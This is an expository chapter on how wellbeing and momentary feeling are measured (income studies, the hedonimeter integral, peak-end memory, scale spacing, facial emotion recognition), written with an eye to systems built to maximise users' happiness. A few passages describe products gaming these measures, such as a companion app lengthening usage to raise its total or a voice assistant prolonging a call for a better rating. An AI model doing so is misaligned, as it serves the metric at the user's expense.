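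Disabato and colleagues report that confirmatory studies across the literature found latent correlations of 0.62 to 0.98 between hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing. A series of exploratory studies separated subjective, psychological and social wellbeing, with correlations of only 0.30 to 0.60. But in those studies two of Ryff's dimensions, self-acceptance and environmental mastery, grouped mainly with subjective wellbeing. So even the evidence for several kinds of wellbeing does not match the division between hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing that the theories propose.

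Disabato and colleagues propose a hierarchy of wellbeing, with one general factor at the top and specific characteristics at the bottom. This seems a sensible reading of the data. Positive affect and meaning in life typically correlate between 0.38 and 0.54, which is too low to use a measure of one as a measure of the other.

Seligman (2018), in *PERMA and the building blocks of well-being*, accepted the figure of 0.98 and said it convinced him that subjective wellbeing is probably a useful overall measure. He argued that PERMA was still not redundant, because he had meant its elements as components of wellbeing, not as a rival kind. He compared them to the pitches in baseball. Fans' ratings of a pitcher's fastball and curveball may correlate almost perfectly with their ratings of his pitching overall, but a coach who ignored the separate pitches could only tell him to "pitch well". Seligman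 also suspected a halo effect, in which people who feel good about themselves rate themselves highly on everything. He wanted evidence from other people too, such as a husband's rating of the marriage.

His most important point for anyone designing a system concerns interventions, which might affect one element and leave another alone. The arithmetic of correlation allows this. If $X$ is positive emotion, $Y$ is meaning and $c$ is any constant, then

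$$\operatorname{corr}(X+c,\;Y)=\operatorname{corr}(X,\;Y).$$

A survey taken at one time cannot show whether a product will affect two measures alike or differently. For example, an app could raise everyone's positive emotion by one point and add nothing to the meaning in their lives, and the correlation between the two would stay the same. Seligman admitted that little was known about which interventions affect which elements.

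### What happened when researchers asked about income

Kahneman and Deaton wanted to know whether money improves people's feelings as well as their opinion of their lives. They used a survey that Gallup ran in 2008 and 2009, with yes-or-no questions about whether people had felt various emotions during much of the previous day. They measured positive affect by averaging the answers about happiness, enjoyment, and frequent smiling or laughter. They measured life evaluation with Cantril's ladder, on which 0 is the worst possible life for the respondent and 10 is the best.

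Ratings on the ladder rose with the logarithm of income all the way up. Positive affect and freedom from sadness, worry and stress also rose, but only up to about $75,000 a year. The ladder correlated with the measures of feeling at less than 0.31. Other circumstances also had different effects on the ladder and on feeling, which Kahneman and Deaton expressed as multiples of the effect of having roughly four times the income. A headache was associated with a fall in positive affect more than four times as large as the income effect, but with a fall on the ladder only about three-quarters as large. A college degree was associated with a rise on the ladder about half as large as the income effect, and with almost no change in positive affect.

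Matthew Killingsworth, at the University of Pennsylvania, got a different result in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021). He used an app that prompted people at random moments to report how they felt right then, on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". He had 1,725,994 reports from 33,391 employed American adults, who also rated their life satisfaction on a continuous scale. Both measures rose steadily with the logarithm of income. The slope for momentary feeling was practically the same below $80,000 (0.109) as above it (0.110). His participants were not a representative sample, although their incomes were distributed much like those in the US census.

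Killingsworth suspected that the yes-or-no format of the earlier research had affected its results. Even among its poorest respondents, over 70% of answers about positive feelings were already at the top of the scale, so richer people had little room to score higher. In his own data, only 5.5% of responses were at the maximum.

Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the app data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (2023) compared people who ranked equally in happiness within different income bands. Among the least happy 15%, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off. In the middle of the distribution it kept rising at about the same rate, and among the happiest it rose faster above $100,000 than below. Averaging everyone together had hidden these differences.

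The three researchers concluded that the Gallup items had measured unhappiness. They compared the items to a memory test that healthy people pass easily, which can distinguish degrees of dementia but not degrees of intelligence. On this reading, Kahneman and Deaton's finding was true of unhappy people, but they had wrongly extended it to everyone.

Income is therefore a weaker example of a difference between feelings and life evaluation than it seemed in 2010. When Killingsworth measured both on similar scales, both kept rising with income, and the correlations were small: 0.09 for momentary feeling and 0.17 for life satisfaction. Median happiness differed by about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. These data compare different people at one time, so they do not show what a pay rise would do. The contrast between headaches and degrees may also be partly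 due to the question format, since questions that mainly detect unhappiness will be good at detecting its causes.

Studies that measured feeling in other ways have found different relationships with income. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* describes studies of time-use surveys in the United States that found no relationship between income and daily happiness. *Economic development and emotional well-being* used several graded questions about affect in 33 European countries and found that emotional wellbeing was higher in richer countries and rose as countries grew richer. It suggests that poor measurement may explain some of the weaker earlier results.

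### Choosing an instrument means choosing a goal

Suppose the makers of the widower's assistant test it for three months. His positive affect on the PANAS might rise because he has laughed more, and his WHO-5 score might rise if he sleeps better. His life satisfaction might not move, since his bereavement, the largest fact about his life, has not changed. His score for good relations on Ryff's scales might fall because he sees less of his friends. All four results could be accurate. Whether the assistant "improved his wellbeing" would depend on which questionnaire its makers had picked, and if they picked it after seeing the results, the claim would have very little support.

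The response format matters as much as the topic. Many products ask users only whether they were satisfied, yes or no. If nine in ten already say yes, this question has the same defect as the Gallup items. It can detect a reduction in dissatisfaction, but it cannot distinguish mildly content users from delighted ones. A team optimising this number could raise it only by satisfying the remaining tenth, and making the other users happier would not change it.

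Studies of conversational AI often use instruments outside the table. Trials of therapy chatbots commonly use symptom questionnaires such as the PHQ-9, which has nine items on depression, and studies of companion chatbots often measure loneliness. These measures suit the goal of relieving distress. Like the memory test, however, they cannot show improvement in someone who has no symptoms, and a person may be neither depressed nor lonely and still find life rather empty.

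Some researchers also measure the user's relationship with the software. D'Alfonso, Lederman and colleagues (2020), in *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance and Human-Computer Interaction*, discuss a 25-item questionnaire for mental health apps, adapted from one about human therapists. Users rate statements including whether the app seems to understand them and whether it accepts them however they respond. In ordinary therapy, a good alliance between therapist and client predicts a better outcome. For apps, D'Alfonso and colleagues note that the alliance may help by keeping people from giving up early, even if it does not directly predict how well treatment works. A user could therefore rate an app highly and use it every night without being any better off. The questionnaire's developers dropped an item on whether the app felt persuasive because they judged it to have little relevance. D'Alfonso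 and colleagues question that decision, since a whole field is devoted to designing persuasive technology.

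## Adding up moments and comparing people

A questionnaire gives one person's score on one occasion. But most of what a system meant to maximise happiness does will improve some moments and worsen others, or please one user and annoy another. Its designers have to weigh the gains against the losses, so they need scores that they can add and subtract, like lengths.

### The hedonimeter

In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined an ideal instrument, a "psychophysical machine" that would continuously record a person's level of pleasure as a curve. The quantity of happiness between two dates would be the area between the curve and a zero line. Economists call this imaginary device the hedonimeter.

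Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, revived the idea and worked out what it assumes. If $v(t)$ is the valence of a person's experience at time $t$, with unpleasant feelings counted as negative, then the total over a period of length $T$ is

$$H=\int_0^T v(t)\,dt.$$

Kahneman later called this total *objective happiness*. The feelings are subjective, but anyone with the complete record could calculate the total without asking the person's opinion of it. The 1997 paper allows that other things may matter in life, so anyone using the total must first make a separate value judgement that feeling is what counts in the case at hand.

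The mathematics starts from three conditions. Adding a stretch of neutral feeling to a record leaves its total unchanged. Making any moment more pleasant never lowers the total. Replacing one part of a record with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole. If all three hold, then records rank according to

$$\int_0^T g\big(v(t)\big)\,dt,$$

where $g$ is some function that never decreases and has $g(0)=0$. The three conditions do not reveal which function it is. To get the plain integral, one also has to assume that raising two records by the same amount for the same length of time never changes which of them is better.

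This extra condition makes the steps on the scale equal in size. Suppose a person scores the two hours of a steady evening 5 and 5, and the two hours of a mixed evening 2 and 7. The steady evening has the higher total, 10 to 9. But perhaps steps near the top of the scale stand for larger differences in feeling than steps near the bottom, and the square of each score is a truer measure. Squaring keeps the scores in the same order, but the mixed evening now has the higher total, 53 to 50. If the first hour of each evening had been one point better (6 and 5 against 3 and 7), the steady evening would be ahead again, 61 to 58. The extra condition rules out this kind of reversal, in which the same improvement to both evenings changes which one ranks higher.

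Adding up valence over time also requires that zero on the scale mark a neutral experience. Suppose a user spends ten hours with a companion app in March at an average valence of +2, and five hours in April at +3. March has the larger total, 20 against 15. If the true neutral point is 1.5 points higher than the designers thought, the averages become +0.5 and +1.5, and April has the larger total, 7.5 against 5. Any upward shift of more than one point reverses the order.

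The reversal depends on the two records having different lengths. If they covered the same number of hours, moving the zero would change both totals by the same amount. A product that adds up people's feelings only while they are using it treats all their other hours as neutral. It can then raise its total by getting them to use it for longer, as long as their valence stays above its zero.

Kahneman and colleagues think people can recognise a neutral point. They compare it with temperature. Someone who puts one hand in warm water and the other in slightly warmer water will eventually say that neither hand feels hot or cold. The neutral feeling is the same in both hands even though the water temperatures differ.

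### Independence and equal weight

The third condition implies that the value of one stretch of time does not depend on what comes before or after it. This is plainly false for activities. A strenuous afternoon walk is worth more to someone who has sat at a computer all morning than to someone who has been playing tennis. The reply in the 1997 paper is that the condition applies to feelings, and that the afternoon's score already includes any effect of the morning.

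That reply works only if the record is complete. If the widower's laughter in the evening makes the next morning's silence harder to bear, the record will show this only if someone scores the morning too. *Back to Kahneman*, a later article on this theory, calls for measurements that capture every relevant aspect of momentary feeling, and for slices of life that are fully independent of any others they might be combined with. It argues that such slices may be hard to find, which would limit where the method applies.

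The integral also gives every moment the same weight, so the total depends on how long a person spends at each level of feeling, but not on the order. Two bad months followed by two good ones give the same total as the reverse. The scores already include hope and dread, yet many people would still prefer the recovery to the decline. Mitrouchev's *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility* identifies separability and time neutrality as the theory's philosophically doubtful assumptions.

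Equal weighting is easiest to justify when the alternative is to give less weight to later feelings. That alternative favours acts with immediate benefits and delayed harms, which include many self-destructive habits. Learning systems commonly discount later rewards in this way. One can reject that bias and still think the shape of a life matters, but the plain integral does not account for shape.

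### Experience sampling

No hedonimeter exists, so researchers approximate one by experience sampling, which means prompting people during daily life to report how they feel, as Killingsworth's app did. If the prompts come at $n$ random times during a period of length $T$, and $v_i$ is the $i$th answer, then

$$\hat H=\frac{T}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i$$

estimates the area under the curve. With five prompts in a waking day of fifteen hours, each answer stands for three hours.

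The main advantage of reporting feelings in real time is that people do not have to remember them. In several short experiments, doing so also made little or no difference to how people later judged the whole episode. The main weakness is missing answers. Someone who is crying or absorbed in a good conversation may ignore the phone, and the remaining answers then overstate how much of the day was middling. This problem is worse for a product that takes readings only during use, like the widower's assistant.

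### Memory does not add

Much of Kahneman's evidence shows that memory doesn't work like the integral, so researchers can't skip the prompts and just ask people afterwards. In one experiment, people watched short films without plots, some pleasant (a coral reef) and some horrible (an amputation), and moved a knob to show how they felt from moment to moment. Each film had a version of about 45 seconds and one of about two minutes. The average of the most intense moment and the final moment correlated 0.77 with later ratings of the pleasant films and 0.69 with ratings of the horrible ones. After allowing for that average, the researchers found that the length of the film made almost no difference to the ratings. Psychologists call these patterns the peak-end rule and duration neglect.

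Together, the two patterns imply that a bad experience could leave a better memory if it lasted longer and ended more mildly. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) tested this on 32 male students in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*. In the short trial, each student held one hand in moderately painful 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by about one degree but remained unpleasant. The order of the trials varied. The researchers then told the students that they would have to repeat one trial and could choose which.

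Of the 32 students, 22 chose the long trial. None would have if they had been trying to minimise pain. As the peak-end rule predicts, students chose the long trial more often when its ending was less painful. Among the 21 whose discomfort clearly fell during the extra half-minute, 17 chose it, compared with 5 of the other 11. On average, the students judged correctly which trial had lasted longer, so they had not simply lost track of time. In a repeat without the moment-by-moment ratings, 24 of 37 chose the long trial.

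Patients show a weaker version of the effect. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, randomly assigned 682 outpatients to a standard colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera) or to one in which the doctor left the camera's tip in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Patients rated their pain every minute from 0 to 10. During the last three minutes, it averaged 1.7 in the extended group and 2.5 in the standard group. Afterwards, the extended group rated the total discomfort at 4.4 on a ten-centimetre line, and the standard group rated it at 4.9.

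This trial is good evidence that a milder ending improves the memory of a procedure, but poor evidence that people prefer *more* pain. The extended procedures lasted only about a minute longer on average, and the pain during them was slightly lower. Multiplying average pain by average duration gives practically the same total for both groups, about 97 for the extended group and 99 for the standard group. Patients' memories also reflected more than the peak and the end. Their ratings correlated 0.56 with average pain, 0.44 with peak pain, 0.33 with pain in the final minutes, and only 0.10 with duration. Memory in this trial was therefore a fair guide to how intense the pain had been but a very bad guide to how long it had lasted, and the integral depends on both.

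### The experiencing self and the remembering self

Kahneman described this as a conflict between an experiencing self, who lives through the moments, and a remembering self, who judges them afterwards and makes the choices. Anyone setting a welfare goal has to decide which self takes priority when they disagree.

The best argument for the experiencing self is that the pain was real whether or not anyone remembers it. Kahneman and colleagues imagine a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Every morning he has forgotten the shock, so he has no preference between them. Neither his choices nor his memories reflect the harm, but it would be absurd to say that the faulty toaster did him none. People also tend to favor the experiencing self once they see the whole record. When researchers showed people a long and a short record of pain together,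 almost everyone chose the short one, and they followed the peak-end rule only when they judged the records one at a time. This suggests that the students in the cold-water experiment made a mistake by their own standards.

One practical argument for the remembering self is that people decide whether to come back based on what they remember, and a patient who avoids the next colonoscopy may die of a cancer it would have found. In the trial, 53% of the extended group and 48% of the standard group returned for another examination over about five years. That difference could easily be chance, although it became statistically significant after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for the patients' histories and the findings of the examination. But the argument treats a good memory as a means to a longer life, and a full record of that life would include the benefit, so it does not show that the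 memory is itself the patient's welfare.

A deeper argument is that people care about what an episode meant to them and how it turned out, and a list of momentary scores contains neither. A climber may have been cold and frightened for most of an expedition and still be right to call it the best month of her life. The cold-water experiment is not evidence against her, because it used a pain that had no meaning. The students could judge it only by how they remembered it feeling, and they remembered that poorly. The researchers warn that their episodes were short and that people went through them passively.

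Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, sees a moral problem in deciding whether doctors should needlessly prolong a patient's pain so that it ends more gently. Doing so causes more pain but leaves the patient with a better opinion of the procedure. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, replies that the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma.

Moment-to-moment feelings should count more than memory when judging brief discomfort, but the person's own verdict deserves much more weight when judging a year or a career. Many products instead ask for a rating at the end of a call or session. That rating relies on memory of something brief and nearly meaningless, which is where memory is least reliable. A voice assistant that kept a frustrated caller on the line for another minute of friendly chat might well earn a higher rating even though it made the call worse.

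### Can ordered answers rank two groups?

The examples so far have assumed that we can infer something definite about a feeling from a score. Economists describe the link with a *reporting function*, $R=r(H)$, in which $H$ is how happy someone is, $R$ is the answer they choose, and $r$ is unknown except that it rises with $H$. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that ordered answers such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy" therefore can't show which of two groups is happier on average without added assumptions that are unlikely ever to hold.

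The argument is easiest to follow with bell curves. Suppose happiness in group A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while in group B the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation 1.5. Group A is ahead. But the numbers on this scale are arbitrary, and $e^{H}$ puts everyone in the same order as $H$ does. For a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $e^{H}$ is

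$$e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}.$$

That comes to about 4.5 for group A and 6.9 for group B, so group B is now ahead, although nobody's feelings or answers have changed. The new scale stretches the top, where the more varied group has more people. If the group with the higher mean is also the more varied, a scale that stretches the bottom will reverse the ranking. The ranking is safe only if both groups have exactly the same spread, and researchers can hardly establish that from a question with three possible answers.

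In a companion paper subtitled *Empirical Results*, Bond and Lang (2018) re-examined nine well-known findings, including that happiness follows a U-shape over life. The reversals they describe affect familiar conclusions, such as that marriage makes people happier. Their argument also assumes that everyone shares one reporting function, an assumption that favours the happiness researchers. Bond and Lang consistently rejected this assumption when they tested it against the data.

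### How much of the problem remains

One reply is to compare medians instead of averages. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) recommends this because stretching the scale does not change who is in the middle. *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) points out that the usual statistical models already estimated medians, so many of the old results still hold if they are read as results about medians. Medians suit researchers who want to rank groups, but they are less useful as a goal for a system. If five users score 2, 2, 6, 7 and 7, raising both of the 2s to 5 leaves the median at 6, so a system that maximised the median would have no reason to help the two unhappiest people.

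Another reply is that some ways of stretching the scale are implausible. Plant (2024) argues in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales* that departures from equal steps matter only if they are large enough to change a conclusion. Someone could treat a happiness scale like the Richter scale for earthquakes, with each point standing for ten times as much feeling as the one below, but that would be eccentric. People who want to be understood have a reason to space their answers evenly, because listeners will expect it. As Plant says, this shows that even spacing would be rational but does not prove that people do it.

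Kaiser and Oswald found in 2022 that people's satisfaction scores for their jobs, homes and health predict later actions such as quitting, and that the relationship is close to a straight line. Made-up numbers would be unlikely to do this, so the finding is evidence that the scores carry real information. It is weaker evidence that equal steps in score reflect equal steps in *feeling*. That follows only if the chance of quitting rises evenly with felt dissatisfaction. If it doesn't, uneven steps in feeling could offset the uneven rise in quitting and still produce a straight line.

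Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, tackled the spacing directly, and added new survey data in a revision of June 2026. They measure how uneven a scale is by looking at the gaps $\Delta$ between neighbouring answers:

$$C=\frac{\text{SD}(\Delta)}{\text{maxSD}(\Delta)}.$$

SD is the standard deviation of the gaps, and maxSD is the largest value it could take. $C$ is 0 if all the gaps are equal, and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. In April 2026 they asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and then to place eleven markers on a line to show how far apart the numbers had seemed when they answered. The markers between the two ends started in random positions so the layout would not suggest an answer. Among the people who passed the checks, $C$ averaged 0.17. About 36% said they had meant the gaps to be equal, and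 values above 0.5 were rare. Several other methods, including one that compared people's ratings of their own height with their actual height, mostly gave figures between 0.12 and 0.17.

These departures are small but not negligible. Squaring a scale from 0 to 10 turns its gaps into 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, which gives a $C$ of 0.19. So the squaring that made the mixed evening score higher than the steady one is hardly more uneven than the average respondent's own account of the scale. However, respondents were uneven in different ways, and perhaps few stretched the top of the scale as squaring does. The markers also show only what people think they meant by the numbers, and their feelings may be spaced differently.

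To test how much this matters, Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced more than 28,000 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. About 60% of the estimates can change sign if any increasing transformation is allowed, as Bond and Lang's argument requires. If transformations can be no more uneven than those respondents typically report, about 25% can change sign, and almost none of the main findings that were originally statistically significant can. These results are a convincing answer to the claim that happiness data are uninformative.

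It is less reassuring for anyone who wants to maximise, because the relative sizes of effects proved much more fragile than their signs. For example, the estimated extra income needed to make up for being unemployed varies a great deal even under mild departures from equal spacing. A system that trades one thing against another relies on such ratios. Its designers can be fairly confident that sleep and company both raise users' scores, but still have little idea how much company is worth an hour's sleep.

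### One person's seven and another's

Equal steps within each person's scale would not make the scales of different people match. Economists largely gave up on comparing people's feelings, as the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* recounts, until interest revived in the 1970s. A simple model shows what is at stake. Let person $i$'s score be

$$R_i=a_i+b_i\,v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the true valence, $a_i$ is how high or low the person tends to answer, and $b_i$ is how far the answers move when the feeling changes. If $b$ is 2 for one user and 1 for another, the same improvement adds two points to one score and one point to the other. A system that maximised the total of the scores would favour the more expressive user for no good reason. (Whether equal gains to different people ought to count equally is a moral question, which better measurement would not settle.)

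Some evidence suggests that people use rating scales in roughly the same way. Kahneman and colleagues note that the reported pleasure of a sugar solution and the reported pain of an electric shock rise with the strength of the stimulus in similar ways in different people. In an earlier colonoscopy study, doctors' ratings of each patient's discomfort correlated 0.67 with the patient's own. That correlation would be unlikely if patients used the numbers in very different ways, but it allows for moderate differences. Most feelings also lack a measurable stimulus, such as the concentration of a sugar solution, to check the ratings against.

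Plant distinguishes noise from bias. Noise occurs when some people answer a little high and others a little low at random, and these errors cancel out in a large group. There would be bias if, for example, Finns as a group answered higher than other people who feel the same, and collecting more data wouldn't remove it. From his review of the evidence, Plant concludes that large biases are unlikely and small ones possible. He thinks that, at worst, researchers might have to conclude that women are happier than men rather than the reverse, and reorder the international rankings slightly.

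A randomised trial avoids part of the problem. Random assignment should spread habitual high and low scorers evenly between the groups, so the differences in $a_i$ cancel out on average. The differences in $b_i$ remain, and the average effect gives more weight to people whose answers change more. This is tolerable for most products, but would be less so if the app helped reserved people and harmed expressive ones.

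### What a change within one person shows

Comparing someone only with themselves removes both differences if $a$ and $b$ stay the same. If the widower scores 4 on Monday and 6 on Tuesday, he probably felt better on Tuesday. The steps on the scale need not be equal for this conclusion, as long as higher numbers mean better feelings. But a later rise from 6 to 8 might not be as large an improvement, and he might not have gained more than a neighbour who went from 5 to 6.

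When there are many reports, a system can check whether the spacing matters by sorting the scores from each period and comparing them place by place. If he gave 2, 4, 5, 5 and 7 in one week and 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 in a later one, the later week is at least as high in every place, so its total is larger however the scale is spaced. The steady and mixed evenings fail this check because 5 is higher than 2 but lower than 7. A cautious system would claim an improvement only when the scores pass the check, or when the result holds for any spacing that people plausibly use.

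Over longer periods his scale may shift. If he scores 4 in spring and 6 in autumn, he may feel better, or he may have got used to lonely evenings and started to call an ordinary one a 6. Kahneman and colleagues assume that a person's scale stays constant across the periods they compare, but accept that this assumption is likely to fail when the situations are radically different, as between infancy and adulthood. Bereavement may change his situation enough for it to fail too. Asking him whether he feels better than he did in spring would not settle the question, because his answer would rely on memory. Having him score the same written description of a stranger's day both times would help, since a change in that score would suggest that he was using the numbers differently.

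Even a real improvement may have nothing to do with the assistant, because grief often eases with time. The designers could switch a feature on and off on randomly chosen evenings and compare his scores. A slow drift in his mood or in how he uses the rating scale would then affect both kinds of evening about equally. The method fails if the feature's effects last into the following days, or if the assistant itself changes what he calls a good evening.

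## Inferring feeling from faces, voices, text and phones

Experience sampling works only if people answer the prompts. Cameras and microphones can record people without prompting them, so designers try to infer feeling from signals that people give off anyway. Gratch mentions posture, pupil dilation, brain waves and breathing rate, which one group of researchers measured using only the WiFi in a home.

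### From a recording to a number

*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail one way to turn a signal into an estimate of feeling. Alan Cowen, the co-founder of Hume AI, led the work. People in North America, Europe and Japan watched short videos of events such as births, accidents and practical jokes while a webcam recorded their faces. Most of them then chose which of 34 emotion words described their reaction and rated the intensity of each word they chose from 1 to 100. The researchers collected 45,231 recordings of reactions to 2,185 videos.

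Software first located the face in each frame. A neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights, then took in up to a second of video at six frames per second. It reduced the face in each frame to 1,024 numbers and tracked how these changed from frame to frame. It produced 30 scores, each predicting the proportion of onlookers who would apply a particular label, such as boredom, to the face.

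The network had learned to do this from 247,292 clips of faces on YouTube, which English speakers in India had labelled. Its scores were therefore predictions of what those raters would have said. To get from there to feelings, Cowen and colleagues needed another step. They took the average and the maximum of each score over a recording, added 42 ratings by human observers in the United States, and fitted a linear model:

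$$\hat y=w_0+\sum_{j=1}^{102}w_j x_j.$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_{102}$ are the scores and ratings, and $\hat y$ estimates how strongly a video made people feel a given emotion. The weights $w_j$ are those that bring the estimates closest to what viewers reported.

The recording conditions also affect the final number. In pilot tests, some participants said they had suppressed their reactions, so the researchers added an instruction to "react in a way that would allow others to understand your feelings." The weights therefore come from people who were trying to show their feelings, unlike the widower alone in his kitchen.

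### The label decides what the software predicts

A label is the answer that software learns to reproduce during training. It can come from the person's own report, from observers who say what they see, or from the emotion an actor was asked to portray, and labels from different sources often differ.

Suppose the widower smiles politely at a joke he has already heard twice. He would label the recording "not amused", but observers would probably label it "amused". Software trained on observers' labels, as Amazon's Rekognition was, would predict "amused", and its makers would count that as correct. They could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy for a product that was wrong about his feelings every time he was being polite. Hume AI's voice tool likewise estimates how frustrated a caller *sounds*, and a furious caller who stays polite may not sound frustrated.

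Acted expressions are convenient because the developer knows which emotion the actor was supposed to show. But they mostly record what people believe an emotion looks like. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) compared studies of posed and spontaneous faces, and found that people produce the textbook expression much more reliably when they pose than when they feel something. It also describes an early study in which members of the Fore, a remote people of Papua New Guinea, posed faces to match short stories. American students identified the happy pose 73% of the time and the fearful one only 18%. This suggests that beliefs about smiling are widely shared, but the study didn't measure what people's faces do when they are happy.

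*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 kinds of emotion. The actors portrayed only happiness, fear and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. People who rated the photographs drew different conclusions when they could read the scenario.

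When the goal is welfare, the person's own report is the best of the three labels because it is the only one that concerns their experience. It costs more to collect, and a model trained on it reproduces any flaws in the reports.

### How often happy people smile

Much commercial software has assumed what Barrett and colleagues call the common view, that each basic emotion has a distinctive facial expression. In 2018, Microsoft's website still described several emotions, including happiness, as "universally communicated with particular facial expressions".

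Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence for six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The largest analysis they cite combined 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, the expected expression appeared in 22% of the relevant emotional episodes, with a range of 11% to 35% across individual emotions. Expression intensity correlated 0.31 with the measure of emotion. They concluded that expressions carry information but are not reliable or specific enough to justify inferring a person's emotional state from them.

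Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, found similar results. The co-occurrence of emotion and expression averaged 0.13 when they counted only complete expressions and 0.23 when they also counted partial ones. The correlation between the intensity of the emotion and the intensity of the expression was 0.30.

A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. It pointed out that the association is as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses across social and personality psychology. Both sides have a point because they are answering different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that feelings influence faces, which is useful for theories of emotion. But expressions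 account for only 9% of the variance in the intensity of a feeling ($0.30^2$), so using them to guess that intensity reduces the typical error by about 5%. That is nearly useless for a system that has to decide whether a particular person is enjoying an evening.

The averages cover six emotions, and "happiness" covers several states. In *Coherence between emotion and facial expression*, Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann (2013) separated amusement from other positive feelings. When researchers compared the same person's responses to different jokes, cartoons or film scenes, amusement correlated with smiling or laughter at 0.56 to 0.73. One study of the pleasantness of pictures found average correlations of 0.36 for women and 0.04 for men. The correlation was 0.19 for happiness brought on by imagining happy scenes.

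The widower's assistant tells jokes to amuse him, and amusement is the one pleasant state that faces show fairly well. If he spent the evening contentedly reading his wife's letters instead, his face might show almost nothing. A system that judged both evenings from video would probably rate the one with jokes higher, even if he preferred the letters. Reisenzein and colleagues thought that neither weak feelings nor deliberate suppression could explain why facial expressions so often fail to match emotions.

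Smiling also depends on company. Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. The researchers looked for the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the mouth. Many psychologists have regarded it as the sign of real enjoyment. Only 8 of 55 winners smiled this way in the first study, and 25 of 119 did in the second. All 8 in the first study were interacting with someone at the time. Interacting with the audience predicted these smiles better than how happy a fighter said he was.

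To infer happiness from a smile, one also needs to know how often people smile when they are *not* happy. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(\text{happy}\mid\text{smile})=\frac{P(\text{smile}\mid\text{happy})\,P(\text{happy})}{P(\text{smile})}.$$

Suppose the widower is happy a fifth of the time, and smiles in 40% of his happy moments and 10% of the others. Then half of his smiles occur when he is happy. If he smiles more often out of politeness, in 20% of his other moments, only a third do. Barrett and colleagues found that most studies do not report how often people smile when they are not happy, so those studies can't be used for this calculation.

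Software that measures facial expressions has not removed the uncertainty. *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, a 2026 study of 148 people, found a correlation of 0.43 between reported joy and joyful expression during cheerful material, and 0.28 for anxiety. *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships*, also from 2026, tested FaceReader, a program that rates facial expressions. Its estimates of valence correlated 0.46 with people's own ratings in one group and 0.87 in another. The second correlation is high, but the gap between the groups means that a developer can't assume it will hold in a new setting. The program's estimates of arousal did not correlate significantly with people's ratings in either group.

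High rates of agreement also need careful reading. *Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor*, a review of research on a computer tutor, describes a comparison of facial software with students' own reports, which agreed 84% of the time for happiness but only 7% for surprise. The overall figure of about 76% counted similar emotions, such as anger and frustration, as a match. A designer could not use such a match to determine whether a student was annoyed with the tutor or with himself.

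### A richer vocabulary of expression

Cowen and his colleague Dacher Keltner, a psychologist at Berkeley, think that research on six emotions and their textbook poses has made faces look less informative than they are. They ran a large video study partly to show this. Participants described at least 21 distinct kinds of experience, including relief, awkwardness and triumph, in both English and Japanese. Facial movements predicted 12 of them.

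The strength of the prediction depended on how many faces the researchers averaged. Predictions from a single American viewer's recording had a correlation of 0.26 with how the average American had felt about a video. With the average of all the recordings, and after a correction for sampling error, the correlation was 0.70. In Japan the figures were 0.14 and 0.80.

Averaging helps because people react very differently to the same video. If a single recording captures a share $s$ of the variance in the average expression, then the average of $N$ recordings captures

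$$s_N=\frac{N s}{1+(N-1)s}.$$

For the American participants, $s$ was 0.145, so ten recordings would capture about 63% of the variance and thirty about 84%. Cowen and colleagues also use $s$ to explain the low correlation for single recordings, which could not have exceeded 0.38 ($\sqrt{0.145}$) however good their model was.

This is strong evidence that faces reveal something about feeling, and it suggests a good use for the technology. A film studio could average over a hundred recorded viewers to learn which scenes people find funny, but an assistant with one user cannot average over people. The 0.70 measures how well faces distinguish one *video* from another, not one *viewer* from another or the widower's good evenings from his bad ones. Even the 0.26 does not measure how well the technology reads an individual, because the researchers compared each prediction with the reports of other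 people who had watched the same video.

In the cultural comparison, models trained on American faces did much worse on Japanese ones, and vice versa, until the researchers adjusted for the usual intensity of expression in each country. Expressions of joy were much more intense in North America and Europe than in Japan. A product tuned in California could therefore misclassify users in Osaka as unhappy when they were only less expressive. Only 61 people took the Japanese survey, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the same problem would arise with reserved and expressive users in the same city.

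### Counting happy words

Written messages seem to offer more direct evidence, since people often say how they feel. The World Happiness Report (2023) describes social media as the largest dataset on emotions, thoughts and behaviour in human history, which could be used to measure wellbeing cheaply and almost in real time.

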